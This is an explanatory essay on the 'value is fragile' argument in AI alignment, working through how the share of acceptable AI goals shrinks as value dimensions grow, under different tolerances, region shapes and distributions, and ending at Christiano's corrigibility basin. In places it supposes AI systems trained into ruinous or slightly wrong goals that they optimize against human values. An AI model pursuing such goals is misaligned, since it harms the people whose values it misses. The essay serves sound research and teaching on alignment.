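# How the Share of Acceptable Goals Shrinks as the Number of Value Dimensions Grows

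## The claim and the picture behind it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. One old argument that this is hard starts from the number of ways a goal can go wrong. People care about happiness, freedom, friendship, novelty, truth and much else, and these concerns are at least partly independent of one another. If a goal has to be nearly right on every one of them, most possible goals fail, and the share that pass falls exponentially with the number of concerns, because each new one multiplies the share by some number below one. With twelve concerns and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, the share is one in a trillion.

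The share of acceptable goals matters because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them directly, and the goals that result may differ from the ones the developers intended. If nearly every goal would be ruinous in a very capable system, a careless training process will almost certainly produce a ruinous one. How small the share is and how careless the process is are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

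### One missing value

The argument goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009), a blog essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He does not object to a strange future. His picture of success is roughly a galaxy of creatures trading goods that no human could imagine, and he expects failures to be dull.

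Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over would find one superb experience and replay it forever. Another mind lacks only a concern for subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky concedes that he does not quite know whether such a mind is possible. He also describes a mind that wants the feeling of having found a perfect lover and does not care whether the lover exists. In his judgement, the futures these minds build are worth close to nothing, even though each mind shares nearly all human values.

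He writes that more than one kind of loss would be enough on its own to destroy all value, but that not every loss would. A calculation that treats every human concern as critical leaves out that qualification and starts with too many dimensions.

The comparison most people remember comes from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to him. MIRI likens the target to a "satisficing threshold", which a system either meets or does not, rather than something engineers improve 10% at a time. MIRI lists this fragility thesis separately from a complexity thesis, which holds that even an idealized version of human preferences takes a great deal of information to describe. The exponential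 argument needs both, because it assumes that there are many dimensions and that the requirement on each is strict. If a strict target had only two dimensions, with a one-in-ten chance on each, 1% of all goals would still be acceptable, which is far more than one in a trillion.

In a forum discussion of the phone-number passage, one participant thought human values were more like a phone book than a phone number. A number missing one digit is useless, but a book of ten numbers missing one is still 90% intact. Similarly, the participant said, someone who stops caring about fishing or snorkeling is still almost the same person, and such changes happen all the time. Another participant asked whether a best friend's values count as a 90% match or a 99.9% match, and thought a superintelligent best friend would be a pretty good outcome. This person was also content with the boredom scenario, so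 not everyone accepts even Yudkowsky's favourite example.

The number and the book differ in how their parts combine. Entries in a book add up, whereas digits behave more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run future, contains a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is 2 to the power −N, which halves with every added factor. With five factors the expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the first is only about 7% as valuable as the second.

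Forethought is modelling how good futures turn out, and the exponential argument is about which goals an AI system might have, so the numbers do not apply directly. But the model shows how one flaw could undo an otherwise excellent result. It does not establish that human values combine by multiplication, and neither does the phone number analogy, since engineers designed phone numbers so that every digit matters. Some values may well combine like digits and others like entries in a book, and anyone calculating the share of acceptable goals has to decide which are which.

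### Two dimensions on paper

The informal argument relies on a picture, which for two dimensions is a square. The horizontal axis shows how much a goal values novelty, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as any goal in the square does), and the vertical axis shows how much it values conscious experience, on the same scale. Each axis is a *value dimension*, one independent respect in which a goal can match or fail to match human values, and d is the number of dimensions, here 2. Each goal is a point in the square, and the list of its coordinates is its *goal vector*. The goal of a mind that lacks boredom but otherwise resembles humans is on the left edge, at the same height as the point for human values.

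Suppose human values sit at 0.6 on novelty and 0.7 on experience. Nobody expects an AI system to hit that point exactly, so goals within 0.1 of it on each axis count as acceptable. These goals form a small square, the *acceptable region*, which runs from 0.5 to 0.7 on novelty and from 0.6 to 0.8 on experience. The *tolerance*, written ε, is the full width of the acceptable window on one dimension, as a share of that dimension's range. Here ε is 0.2, because a margin of plus or minus t gives a tolerance of 2t. With ten dimensions, mistaking the margin for the full width makes the calculated share of acceptable goals too small by a factor of 1,024.

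The small square covers 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the sheet. If a goal lands on the sheet at random, with patches of equal area equally likely, it has a 4% chance of being acceptable. That chance is the *acceptable fraction*. A *distribution over goals* is a rule for how likely each goal vector is, and the one used here is called "uniform".

With a third axis, say for freedom, the sheet becomes a cube, and the acceptable goals fill a smaller cube inside it, with 0.8% of the volume. With d axes the fraction is ε^d, so at d = 10 the acceptable goals make up about one in ten million, even though no single requirement has become stricter.

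### Five choices inside the argument

Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor MIRI's list contains a figure for the share. The phone number is a convenient reference case for calculating one. With ten dimensions, a tolerance of 0.1 on each, a uniform distribution, and a rule that a goal must fall inside all ten windows, the acceptable fraction is one in ten billion, which is also the chance of dialing a particular ten-digit number at random. This result depends on five choices that the informal argument leaves open, and a reasonable person could make each of them differently. The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the others fixed as far as possible.

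| Choice | Reference case | Alternative | Acceptable fraction under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Each window covers a tenth of the range | Each window covers half of the range | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Shape of the region | A box with ten equal sides | The largest ball that fits inside that box | About 1 in 4 trillion |
| Distribution over goals | Uniform | Each coordinate has a 90% chance of landing in its window | About 35% |
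| Measure of agreement | Each coordinate on its own | Direction only, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 | About 1 in 12,500 |
| Near misses | A goal must pass on all ten | Eight of ten are enough | About 1 in 2.7 million |

Tolerance is the choice people most often leave unstated. A comment on the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues for a generous tolerance, on the grounds that humans do not share precise values but mostly behave decently toward one another anyway, partly because they can complain and apologise. On this view, human value occupies a small volume in the space of possible values, but it is "a fuzzy blob" with some width even before anyone allows for error.

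The volume of the acceptable region depends heavily on its shape. A box lets a goal be off by the full margin on every dimension at once, whereas a ball limits the total error, so a large miss on one dimension leaves little room for error on the others. In the reference case, the largest ball that fits inside the box has about 1/400 of the box's volume, and the smallest ball that contains the box has about 250 times its volume. The two balls differ in volume by a factor of exactly 100,000, yet "close to human values" is a fair description of either.

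The distribution has drawn the most complaints. MIRI's complexity thesis is partly about "a randomly generated utility function" (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them), and random generation always follows some distribution. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one critic objected that the central claim was not properly defined, because it would need to specify a way of listing all possible utility functions and then say something about a random sample from that list. The critic allowed that the claim might well be true for typical lists that put the shortest functions first. Another commenter objected to Yudkowsky's phrase "vast majority" on similar grounds, and wanted goals that win out in competition to get far more weight than goals that die out. The comments also include a summary of the original argument, in a comparison with a lottery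 ticket, as "big space, small target, poor aim". The first four words are about geometry, but "poor aim" is a claim about the distribution, and that claim accounts for nearly all of the ten billion in the table.

A fourth decision is how to measure agreement between two goals. The table's alternative is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two goal vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Under this measure the vectors' overall size doesn't matter, so the random draw must be over directions instead of positions. The choice matters because goals can be close by one measure and far apart by another. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives an extreme example in which adding a minus sign to a correct description of human values changes the description by one bit, yet an AI system that optimizes for the result produces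 the worst possible outcome. The two goals have a cosine similarity of −1. The proposal also gives the opposite case, in which the values are a smooth, bowl-shaped function and small changes to its numbers shift the best outcome only slightly.

*On the fragility of values* includes both kinds of case in a toy model. The correct utility function, U, is the lowest score among a hundred components such as friendship, love and autonomy. V is the same function with autonomy left out. V shares 99 of U's hundred components, but an AI that maximizes V has no reason to raise autonomy, so the world it makes scores about zero on U. In the other case, a small error term that always lies between 0 and 1 is added to the complete U. An AI that maximizes the sum falls at most one unit short of the best achievable U, because the error term can't make up for a larger loss. The post concludes that values are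 fragile while people are writing them down and fairly robust once the definition is complete.

Commenters raised two objections to the model. One pointed out that a thing can be plentiful without anyone maximizing it, as carbon dioxide is today. The reply was that this is rare, because the modern world mass-produces only a few of all the molecules possible in nature. Another commenter noted that an AI with the lowest-score rule would turn down a thousandfold gain on every other component to avoid a tiny loss on one. This objection seems fair, and it counts against treating human values as an extreme version of the phone number.

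If value works like a phone number, a goal that is right on nine of ten dimensions is worth nothing and belongs outside the acceptable region. If it works like a phone book, the same goal keeps nine tenths of its value, and excluding it understates the number of tolerable goals. In the reference case, counting goals with at most one miss as acceptable makes the acceptable fraction 91 times larger, and allowing two misses makes it about 3,700 times larger. Whether these goals should count depends partly on how strongly an AI system optimizes for the part it has wrong, which formal models such as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) address.

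### Where the number d comes from

All five choices assume that human values have a definite number of dimensions. Nobody has found these dimensions by inspection, and the same values can have many or few depending on how one writes them down. The 2009 comment thread discusses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose utility function had 8,000 parts. One commenter remarked that anybody could discard all the parts and rebuild a working equivalent knowing only that the aim is to win at chess. On that description d is 1, and human values might likewise be a mass of implementation details for some simpler target. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had emotions, and took joy in carrying out those 8,000 parts whether or not it won, then the parts would be its real target and losing them would be a disaster. Both descriptions of the machine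 are accurate, and the geometry doesn't determine which one captures what matters.

The same difficulty came up in mathematical form in a later forum exchange about a drawing that showed values as curves over a single axis, with overlap between the curves standing for agreement. One participant objected by citing the "curse of dimensionality", a family of problems that arise because volume grows so quickly with the number of dimensions that any neighbourhood of fixed width becomes a negligible part of the whole. Values are functions, this participant wrote, and functions belong to a high-dimensional space, so being off by a bit could easily mean having essentially no overlap. A third person observed that the drawing was one-dimensional in one sense and infinite-dimensional in another, since a curve over a single axis is a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Taken literally,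 the second reading makes the calculation useless, because with infinitely many independent dimensions and any fixed tolerance below 1, the acceptable fraction is zero whatever the values are.

According to the reply to the objection, overlap is harder to achieve in many dimensions, but how much harder depends on how much error one tolerates before the overlap stops counting. People who talk about fragile values, it added, seem to expect that amount to be very low. With a hundred dimensions, the acceptable fraction is about 8 in 10 million trillion trillion if the tolerance on each dimension is 0.5, and 37% if it is 0.99.

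## Computing the fraction when every dimension must be right

The acceptable fraction is simplest to calculate when a goal must be close enough to human values on every dimension. The goal vector is (x₁, …, x_d) and human values are (m₁, …, m_d), with every coordinate between 0 and 1. A goal is acceptable if each xᵢ is within t of the matching mᵢ.

If x₁ is uniformly distributed, the chance that it lands in its window is the window's width, ε = 2t. If the dimensions are also independent, so that knowing a goal's position on one doesn't help predict its position on another, the chance that x₁ and x₂ both land in their windows is ε × ε. Each further dimension multiplies the result by ε, so the fraction for d dimensions is ε^d.

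The acceptable region is a box because every dimension must be within its tolerance. The uniform distribution lets us treat a window's width as a probability. Without some distribution there is no probability to calculate, which is why *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* can prove that ruinous goals exist among those that pass strict alignment tests but can't calculate how often training would produce one. We can multiply the probabilities because the dimensions are independent. Using the full width 2t assumes that no window extends past the end of its scale, and writing the product as a power assumes that all the tolerances are equal.

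### Ten windows and 4,063 airmen

Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions, and an old set of body measurements shows how much the answer can change when it fails. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) asked how many US Air Force flyers were average in build, using ten measurements that matter for clothing design. A man counted as roughly average on a measurement if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 met this criterion for height, 302 of those also met it for chest circumference, and none met it for all ten measurements.

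Men's heights are not uniformly distributed, so the tolerance here is the share of men inside the window, not the window's share of the range in centimetres. These shares ran from 24% for the waist to 42% for the neck. If the ten measurements were independent, multiplying the shares would predict the share of men who remain at each stage.

| Measurements applied | Men remaining | Men remaining if the measurements were independent |
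|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 3 | 143 | 82 |
| 5 | 28 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the pass rates for nine measurements predicts that 0.05 men would pass them all, but two did. The product was too small by a factor of about 40 because body measurements are correlated. Tall men tend to have long arms, for example, so a man who passes on one measurement is more likely to pass on the next. The product did roughly predict how the number of passing men fell as measurements were added. Nobody has comparable data for the goals of AI systems, so the size of the correction there is unknown.

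Small changes in the tolerances can change the result a lot. In a bell-shaped population, a window of 0.3 standard deviations either side of the mean holds about 24% of people, and multiplying that share across ten dimensions gives 1 person in 1.9 million. But Daniels had data in whole centimetres and set the limits to match, which made most of the windows a little wider. Multiplying the shares of men who actually fell within each window gives 1 in 350,000, about five times as many.

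### Targets near the end of a scale

The formula ε^d also assumes that the target is far enough from the ends of its range for the whole window to fit. Corso, who taught computer science at SUNY at Buffalo, had students assume "without loss of generality" that a small box lies entirely inside a larger cube. That is reasonable in his exercise, which fixes the box's volume and asks for the length of its sides. It is less reasonable for values, where people choose the margin of error but human values determine the target, which may be near the end of its range.

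Some of those targets are presumably at the end of the scale. If the right weight on cruelty for its own sake is 0, a margin of 0.05 on either side would give a window from −0.05 to 0.05. But no goal on the scale has a negative weight, so only the half from 0 to 0.05 counts, and the tolerance falls from 0.1 to 0.05. In the reference case of ten dimensions at 0.1, three such targets make the acceptable fraction eight times smaller. Extending the scale down to −1, so that goals can be averse to cruelty, doesn't help. The whole window then fits, but the range is twice as long, so the tolerance is still 0.05. It also halves the tolerance on every other dimension extended the same way.

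The effect is much larger for loose tolerances. A window of width 0.9 centered on the target fits inside the scale only if the target lies between 0.45 and 0.55. On the two-dimensional sheet, human values are at 0.6 on novelty and 0.7 on experience, so a margin of 0.45 gives windows that stop at 1 and have widths of 0.85 and 0.75. The acceptable share of the sheet is then 64%, where ε^2 would give 81%. If the targets on 100 dimensions are placed at random on their scales, the same margin gives an average fraction of about 2×10⁻¹⁶, against 2.7×10⁻⁵ for targets in the middle. Anyone who starts from a margin of error should therefore cut each window off at the ends of its scale and use the remaining width as ε for that dimension.

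### How fast the fraction falls

With ε measured in that way, the fraction depends only on ε and the number of dimensions. In the table, 10⁻¹⁰ means one in ten billion, and the last column shows how many added dimensions make the fraction ten times smaller.

| Tolerance ε | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | Dimensions per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 8×10⁻³¹ | 9×10⁻³⁰² | 3.3 |
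| 0.9 | 0.35 | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 1.7×10⁻⁴⁶ | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4×10⁻⁵ | 229 |

People who think alignment is hard will point to the rows, where the fraction of acceptable goals falls exponentially towards zero as dimensions are added. For any fixed tolerance below 1, each further tenfold cut takes the same number of extra dimensions. Even if the requirement on each dimension rejects only 1% of the range, only about 4 goals in 100,000 are acceptable with a thousand dimensions.

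At d = 100, the fraction ranges from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at a tolerance of 0.1 to more than a third at 0.99. Each dimension reduces the fraction by log₁₀(1/ε) powers of ten, where ε is the tolerance. That is 1 power of ten at a tolerance of 0.1 and about 0.004 at 0.99, so reducing the fraction to one in a trillion takes 12 dimensions at 0.1 and about 2,750 at 0.99.

A random goal falls outside its window on d × (1 − ε) dimensions on average, and when ε is close to 1, the acceptable fraction is close to e^(−d(1−ε)). With 100 dimensions at 0.99, a goal misses once on average, and the chance that it never misses is about e^(−1), or 37%. With 1,000 dimensions, it misses ten times on average and rarely passes on all of them. A quick way to check someone else's claim is to calculate the average number of misses. If it is much larger than 1, only a tiny share of goals will pass on every dimension, even if each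 window looks generous on its own.

For a fraction r of all goals to pass, each tolerance ε must be r^(1/d). In ten dimensions, 1% of goals pass when each window covers 63% of its range. For half of all goals to pass, ε must be about 0.933 at d = 10, 0.993 at d = 100 and 0.9993 at d = 1,000. At d = 1,000, each requirement can rule out only 0.07% of its range.

### When the tolerance widens with d

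The fraction stops shrinking if the tolerance rises toward 1 as dimensions are added, following 1 − c/d for some constant c. A random goal then misses on c dimensions on average, however large d is, and the fraction (1 − c/d)^d approaches e^(−c). With c = 1, the fraction is 0.349 at d = 10, 0.366 at d = 100 and 0.3677 at d = 1,000, and its limit is 0.3679. With c = 0.69, the limit is about one half.

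If the rejected part of each range shrinks more slowly than 1/d, the fraction still approaches zero as d grows. For example, if the rejected part is 1/√d, the tolerance rises from 0.9 at 100 dimensions to 0.99 at 10,000, but the fraction falls from 2.7×10⁻⁵ to about 2×10⁻⁴⁴.

Whether tolerances would widen depends on where the extra dimensions come from. Suppose an analyst splits friendship, a single dimension with a tolerance of 0.5, into ten finer ones, such as loyalty and candour. The value itself has not changed, so half of all goals should still pass, which requires a tolerance of 0.933 on each part. If the analyst keeps 0.5 on each part, the fraction falls to about one in a thousand only because the value is described in more detail. Similarly, for half of all possible settings of Deep Blue's 8,000 parts to play acceptable chess, each part would need a tolerance of 0.9999.

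If the extra dimensions are separate concerns, each as critical as boredom is in Yudkowsky's example, there is no reason for the tolerances to widen, and the exponential argument still holds. MIRI's complexity thesis doesn't settle whether the description of human values is long because it covers many separate concerns or because it describes the same concerns in finer detail. A large d that comes from finer detail is weak evidence that the fraction is small.

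### Unequal tolerances

The derivation also works for windows of different sizes. If the tolerances are ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the fraction is their product.

If ten of a thousand dimensions are strict, with a tolerance of 0.1, and any value is acceptable on the other 990, each lax dimension contributes a factor of 1. The acceptable fraction is then 10⁻¹⁰, the same as if the lax dimensions did not exist. If the lax dimensions instead have a tolerance of 0.99, their factors multiply to about 5×10⁻⁵, and the fraction drops to about 5×10⁻¹⁵. At 0.9, the fraction is about 5×10⁻⁵⁶, and the lax dimensions account for far more of the shrinkage than the strict ones. The two groups contribute equally when the lax tolerance is about 0.977.

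Replacing each tolerance with the average of them all can greatly overstate the product. Forethought illustrates its toy model of the future's value with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. If these were tolerances, their average would be 0.78, and six dimensions at 0.78 would pass 23% of goals. The actual product is 2%, because the 0.03 tolerance caps it at 3% however wide the other five are. The right average is the geometric mean, the sixth root of the product, which here is 0.53.

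The same rule works for probabilities that people estimate directly, without ranges or widths. An online essay on AI successors to humanity gives six such estimates, including an 80% chance that the successors would be conscious and a 90% chance that they would get bored. The product of the six is 46%, the chance that everything on the list goes right. The essay also gives the product of the six chances of failure, 4 in 10 million, as the chance of a future that keeps nothing of value. A reader objected that if a single loss is enough to ruin the future, as the fragility thesis holds, the relevant number is the chance of at least one failure, which is 54%. Both multiplications are correct, but the 4 in 10 million figure is relevant only to someone who thinks that value survives until every part of it is gone.

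### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to quote d without ε. If human values have a thousand dimensions, the acceptable fraction is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at a tolerance of 0.1 per dimension, but about 90% at a tolerance of 0.9999. Quoting ε without d is just as bad. A goal that is "within 1% of perfect on everything" has a tolerance of 0.02 on each dimension and sounds far easier to hit than it is. At ten dimensions, the fraction for that target is about 10⁻¹⁷.

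Using the margin instead of the full width makes the fraction too small by a factor of 2^d. With 100 dimensions and windows of width 0.99, for example, 37% of goals are acceptable. Using the margin of 0.495 instead gives 3×10⁻³¹, which would wrongly look like overwhelming evidence for fragility.

It is also easy to make the fraction too small by applying a tight tolerance to dimensions on which any value would do. Someone who lists a thousand human concerns and gives each a tolerance of 0.1 will get 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, when only ten of the concerns may be critical and the answer may be 10⁻¹⁰. But if the other 990 dimensions each have a tolerance of 0.99, leaving them out makes the fraction about 20,000 times too large. Leaving them out is safe only if their rejected shares add up to well under 1, which for 990 dimensions means tolerances of about 0.9999 or more.

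## Choosing the shape of the acceptable region

If the acceptable region is a box with the same margin on every dimension, whether a goal is acceptable depends only on its largest error. With a hundred value dimensions and a margin of 0.1 on each, a goal that matches human values exactly on ninety-nine dimensions but is off by 0.11 on the last falls outside the box. A goal that is off by 0.1 on all hundred falls inside it, although the sum of its squared errors is about 83 times as large.

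A separate limit on the error in each dimension is the right rule if one large error is enough to make a goal unacceptable. If errors accumulate instead, so that many small ones do as much harm as one large one, a limit on the total squared error makes more sense, and the acceptable region is a ball. People who expect to keep correcting an AI system after building it might require only that the correction process end at an acceptable goal, even if it starts at an unacceptable one. The set of starting goals for which it does so is the *basin*, and its shape depends on how the correction works.

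### The volume of a ball

A ball of radius r around human values m contains every goal x whose total squared error, (x₁ − m₁)² + … + (x_d − m_d)², is at most r². Its volume is π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. When d is even, the denominator is (d/2)!, so the volume is πr² at d = 2 and π⁵r¹⁰/120, or about 2.55r¹⁰, at d = 10.

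Keith Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, derives the formula for the volume of a d-dimensional ball by integrating a bell-shaped function, e^(−|x|²/2), over the whole space in two ways. Integrating one coordinate at a time gives a product of d identical factors, which equals (2π)^(d/2). Integrating over thin shells around the centre gives 2^(d/2) Γ(d/2 + 1) times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Setting the two results equal gives the volume.

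The largest ball that fits inside the unit cube has radius 0.5. It fills 0.79 of the square at d = 2, 0.52 of the cube at d = 3 and 0.0025 at d = 10. At d = 100 it fills about 2×10⁻⁷⁰, even though it touches every face. American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* (2011) explains the decline by noting that a 100-dimensional cube has only 200 faces for the ball to touch but 2¹⁰⁰ corners that the ball does not reach, and nearly all the volume lies towards the corners.

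This result makes values look extremely fragile, but part of the collapse happens because the standard gets stricter as dimensions are added. A fixed radius allows the same total error for a hundred dimensions as for two, so the typical error it allows on each dimension falls from 0.35 to 0.05, about one-seventh as much.

### Holding the average error fixed

If the radius is t√d, a goal is acceptable when its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is at most t, so the requirement stays the same as d grows. With t = 0.1 and d = 10, the radius is 0.316 and the ball covers 2.6×10⁻⁵ of the cube, while the box of ±0.1 covers 10⁻⁷. The ball is larger because it contains the box, since a goal with no single error above 0.1 cannot have a root-mean-square error above 0.1.

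The ball's advantage over the box grows with d. Keith Ball points out that a ball of volume 1 has a radius of about √(d/2πe), so a ball of radius t√d has a volume of roughly (4.13t)^d / √(πd). The box has a volume of (2t)^d. Limiting the average error instead of the worst error therefore has about the same effect as doubling the tolerance. At d = 100 and t = 0.1, the ball covers 2.4×10⁻⁴⁰ of the cube and the box covers 1.3×10⁻⁷⁰. A random draw is very unlikely to land in either, but it is about 10³⁰ times more likely to land in the ball.

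The volume formula becomes misleading for larger t because it counts the whole ball, including any part outside the cube, where there are no goals. At t = 0.1, the ball starts to extend outside the cube once d passes 25, but the part outside is negligible. At t = 0.25 and d = 1,000, the formula gives the ball 2.7 trillion times the volume of the cube, but the ball contains only a 2.5×10⁻²⁰ fraction of the goals because almost all of it is outside the cube.

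### The threshold at 0.289

If a goal's value x on each dimension is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.5, the average of (x − 0.5)² is 1/12. With many independent dimensions, the average squared error of a single random goal is also close to 1/12, for the same reason that the average of many dice rolls is close to 3.5. Most goals therefore have a root-mean-square error close to √(1/12), or 0.289.

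The squared error on one dimension has a standard deviation of 0.0745, so the average over d dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.0745/√d. At d = 100, the average squared error has a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. A tolerance of t = 0.3 sets the limit at 0.09, almost one standard deviation above the mean, and about 81% of goals pass. A tolerance of t = 0.25 sets the limit at 0.0625, nearly three standard deviations below the mean, and 0.2% pass. As d grows, the spread narrows until nearly every goal falls between the two limits, passing at t = 0.3 and failing at t = 0.25.

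| Standard (central target, uniform goals) | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error at most 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3×10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ |
| Average error at most 0.1 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁴⁰ | 3×10⁻³⁸⁶ |
| Worst error at most 0.25 | 0.001 | 8×10⁻³¹ | 9×10⁻³⁰² |
| Average error at most 0.25 | 19% | 0.2% | 2.5×10⁻²⁰ |
| Worst error at most 0.3 | 0.6% | 6.5×10⁻²³ | 1.4×10⁻²²² |
| Average error at most 0.3 | 62% | 81% | 99.7% |

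The fraction rises with the number of dimensions only in the last row. Below the threshold, the fraction of goals inside the ball shrinks exponentially, as it does for the box at any tolerance short of the full range. Above the threshold, the ball comes to contain nearly all goals. So the exponential argument applies to a ball only if the average error it allows is smaller than the error of a typical random goal.

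Averages over many independent coordinates tend to settle near one value, which is an example of *concentration of measure*. Distances concentrate too. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025), a set of worked exercises, restates a textbook theorem by the mathematician Roman Vershynin. Under mild conditions on the coordinates, the length of a random vector with independent coordinates, each with a mean square of 1, differs from √d by an amount that does not grow with d. For uniform goals and a central target, the distance from a random goal to human values is about 2.9 at d = 100 and 28.9 at d = 10,000, give or take 0.13 in both cases. Almost all goals therefore lie in a thin shell around the target, and the shell's radius grows with d while its thickness stays the same.

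As d grows, the accepted share therefore rises from almost none to nearly all over a narrower range of t. At d = 100, it climbs from about 2% to about 98% as t goes from 0.263 to 0.314. At d = 10,000, it makes the same climb between 0.286 and 0.291, so a disagreement in the third decimal place of the tolerance can determine whether human values look fragile or robust.

*High Dimensional Space Oddity* (Bar and Pozdnyakov, 2024) describes a similar jump in a problem with many targets. A ball sits at every corner of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, and the question is how much of the light from a lamp at the centre the balls block. In three dimensions, eight balls of radius 1 block 73% of it. The number of balls doubles with each added dimension, yet the share of light they block falls to zero unless the balls grow too. As d grows, they block almost nothing if the radius stays below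 about 0.60√d and almost everything if it stays above that. Near the critical size, with many dimensions, changing the radius by 1 is enough to switch between the two. This matters for a natural reply to the fragility argument, that there must be many acceptable goals and not just one, because even 2^d separate targets cover a vanishing share if each has a fixed size.

### How far the threshold moves

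The threshold of 0.289 assumes uniform goals and a target in the middle of every scale. A target at m has an average squared error of 1/12 + (m − 0.5)². For the two targets on the sheet, 0.6 for novelty and 0.7 for experience, the threshold would be about 0.33. It is √(1/6), or 0.408, if the targets are random. If every target is at the end of its scale, it is 0.577.

A given tolerance is stricter when the threshold is higher. With a hundred dimensions and central targets, 81% of goals have an average error of at most 0.3. With random targets, the average share is about 5 in a million. Testing a tolerance against a target in the middle of every scale, because the arithmetic is easier, can therefore overestimate the share of acceptable goals by a factor of more than 100,000.

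The threshold also depends on the distribution over goals. If goals cluster around human values with a typical error of 0.1 on each dimension, the threshold is 0.1. In general, extra dimensions make success rarer when the typical error of the process that produces the goals is larger than the tolerance, and more reliable when that error is smaller.

### What an average hides

In the bottom row of the table, 81% of random goals pass the test even though they have nothing to do with human values, so passing is weak evidence that a goal is acceptable. With a hundred dimensions, a typical goal that passes at t = 0.3 is still off by more than 0.3 on roughly 40 of them. The worst possible error against a central target is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to a total squared error that can be as high as 9. A goal could therefore be as wrong as possible on 36 dimensions and still pass if it were perfect on the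 other 64.

Much stricter limits on average error have the same weakness. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is at 0 on novelty, where human values are at 0.6, so its squared error on that dimension is 0.36. If it is perfect everywhere else, it meets a root-mean-square error limit of 0.1 once there are at least 36 dimensions, because the dimensions it gets right dilute its error on novelty. The box of ±0.1 rejects it however many dimensions there are.

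If the acceptable region is a ball in many dimensions, a randomly drawn goal that counts as good enough would also almost certainly be just barely good enough. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so at d = 100 fewer than 3 in 100,000 of the goals in the ball lie within 90% of the radius from the center. Any later drift would therefore be likely to push the goal out. Wang and Braunstein (2021), in *Life in a random universe*, compare such a ball to an orange that is almost all peel. They were examining cosmologist Dennis Sciama's argument that if the constants of nature were random, a universe with life in it would almost certainly be one where life was barely possible.

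Wang and Braunstein consider a region that is a ball in 42 dimensions, of which observers know only 29. They find that a random point in the ball has a 5.5% chance of appearing to lie within 5% of the boundary. In a box, where each dimension has its own limits, the chance that at least one of the 29 known coordinates is within 5% of an end of its window is about 95%. Their example concerns constants of nature rather than goals, but people who test AI systems are also likely to see only some of the relevant dimensions. If the true region is a ball, a goal can look comfortably acceptable on every dimension they test while sitting at the very edge of the region.

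### Long, thin and tilted regions

One remedy for the boredom problem is to give some dimensions more weight in the total. The ball then becomes an ellipsoid, short along the heavily weighted dimensions and long along the others. Keith Ball gives its volume as the volume of a ball of radius 1 times the product of the half-lengths of its axes.

At d = 10, an ellipsoid with all ten half-lengths equal to 0.2 is a ball, and it covers 2.6×10⁻⁷ of the cube. Doubling five of the half-lengths and halving the other five leaves the volume unchanged. If the five short half-lengths then shrink to 0.01, the fraction falls to 2.6×10⁻¹². Lengthening the long axes can recover only part of that loss, because each dimension has a limited range. Even if any value were acceptable on the five long dimensions, the fraction would be 5×10⁻¹⁰, the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 0.01.

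Giving a dimension more weight can keep the ball from accepting a goal that omits it, but also shrinks the region. At d = 100 and t = 0.1, giving novelty a hundred times the weight of the other dimensions limits its error to 0.1 and makes the region ten times smaller. Raising all hundred weights a hundredfold makes the region 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller, and the fraction drops to about 2×10⁻¹⁴⁰, far below the box's 10⁻⁷⁰. A box is therefore a better choice than a ball for someone who thinks every dimension is critical.

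A region can also be long in a direction that doesn't line up with any single value. Perhaps a goal may put more weight on novelty than humans do, as long as it also puts more weight on conscious experience to keep the two in balance. On the two-dimensional sheet, that might give an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees, with half-lengths of 0.4 and 0.04, which covers 5% of the sheet. An analyst who looked at one dimension at a time would see that novelty and experience can each range over a width of 0.57, and would multiply these widths to get 32%. The product of axis lengths gives the right answer only for the region's own axes, which may be mixtures of the values on anyone's list.

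### Christiano's basin

The best-known argument that the target is larger than it looks concerns *corrigible* AI systems, meaning those that accept correction. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word broadly, for a system that helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claims that corrigibility marks out "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", and that alignment is therefore not a narrow target.

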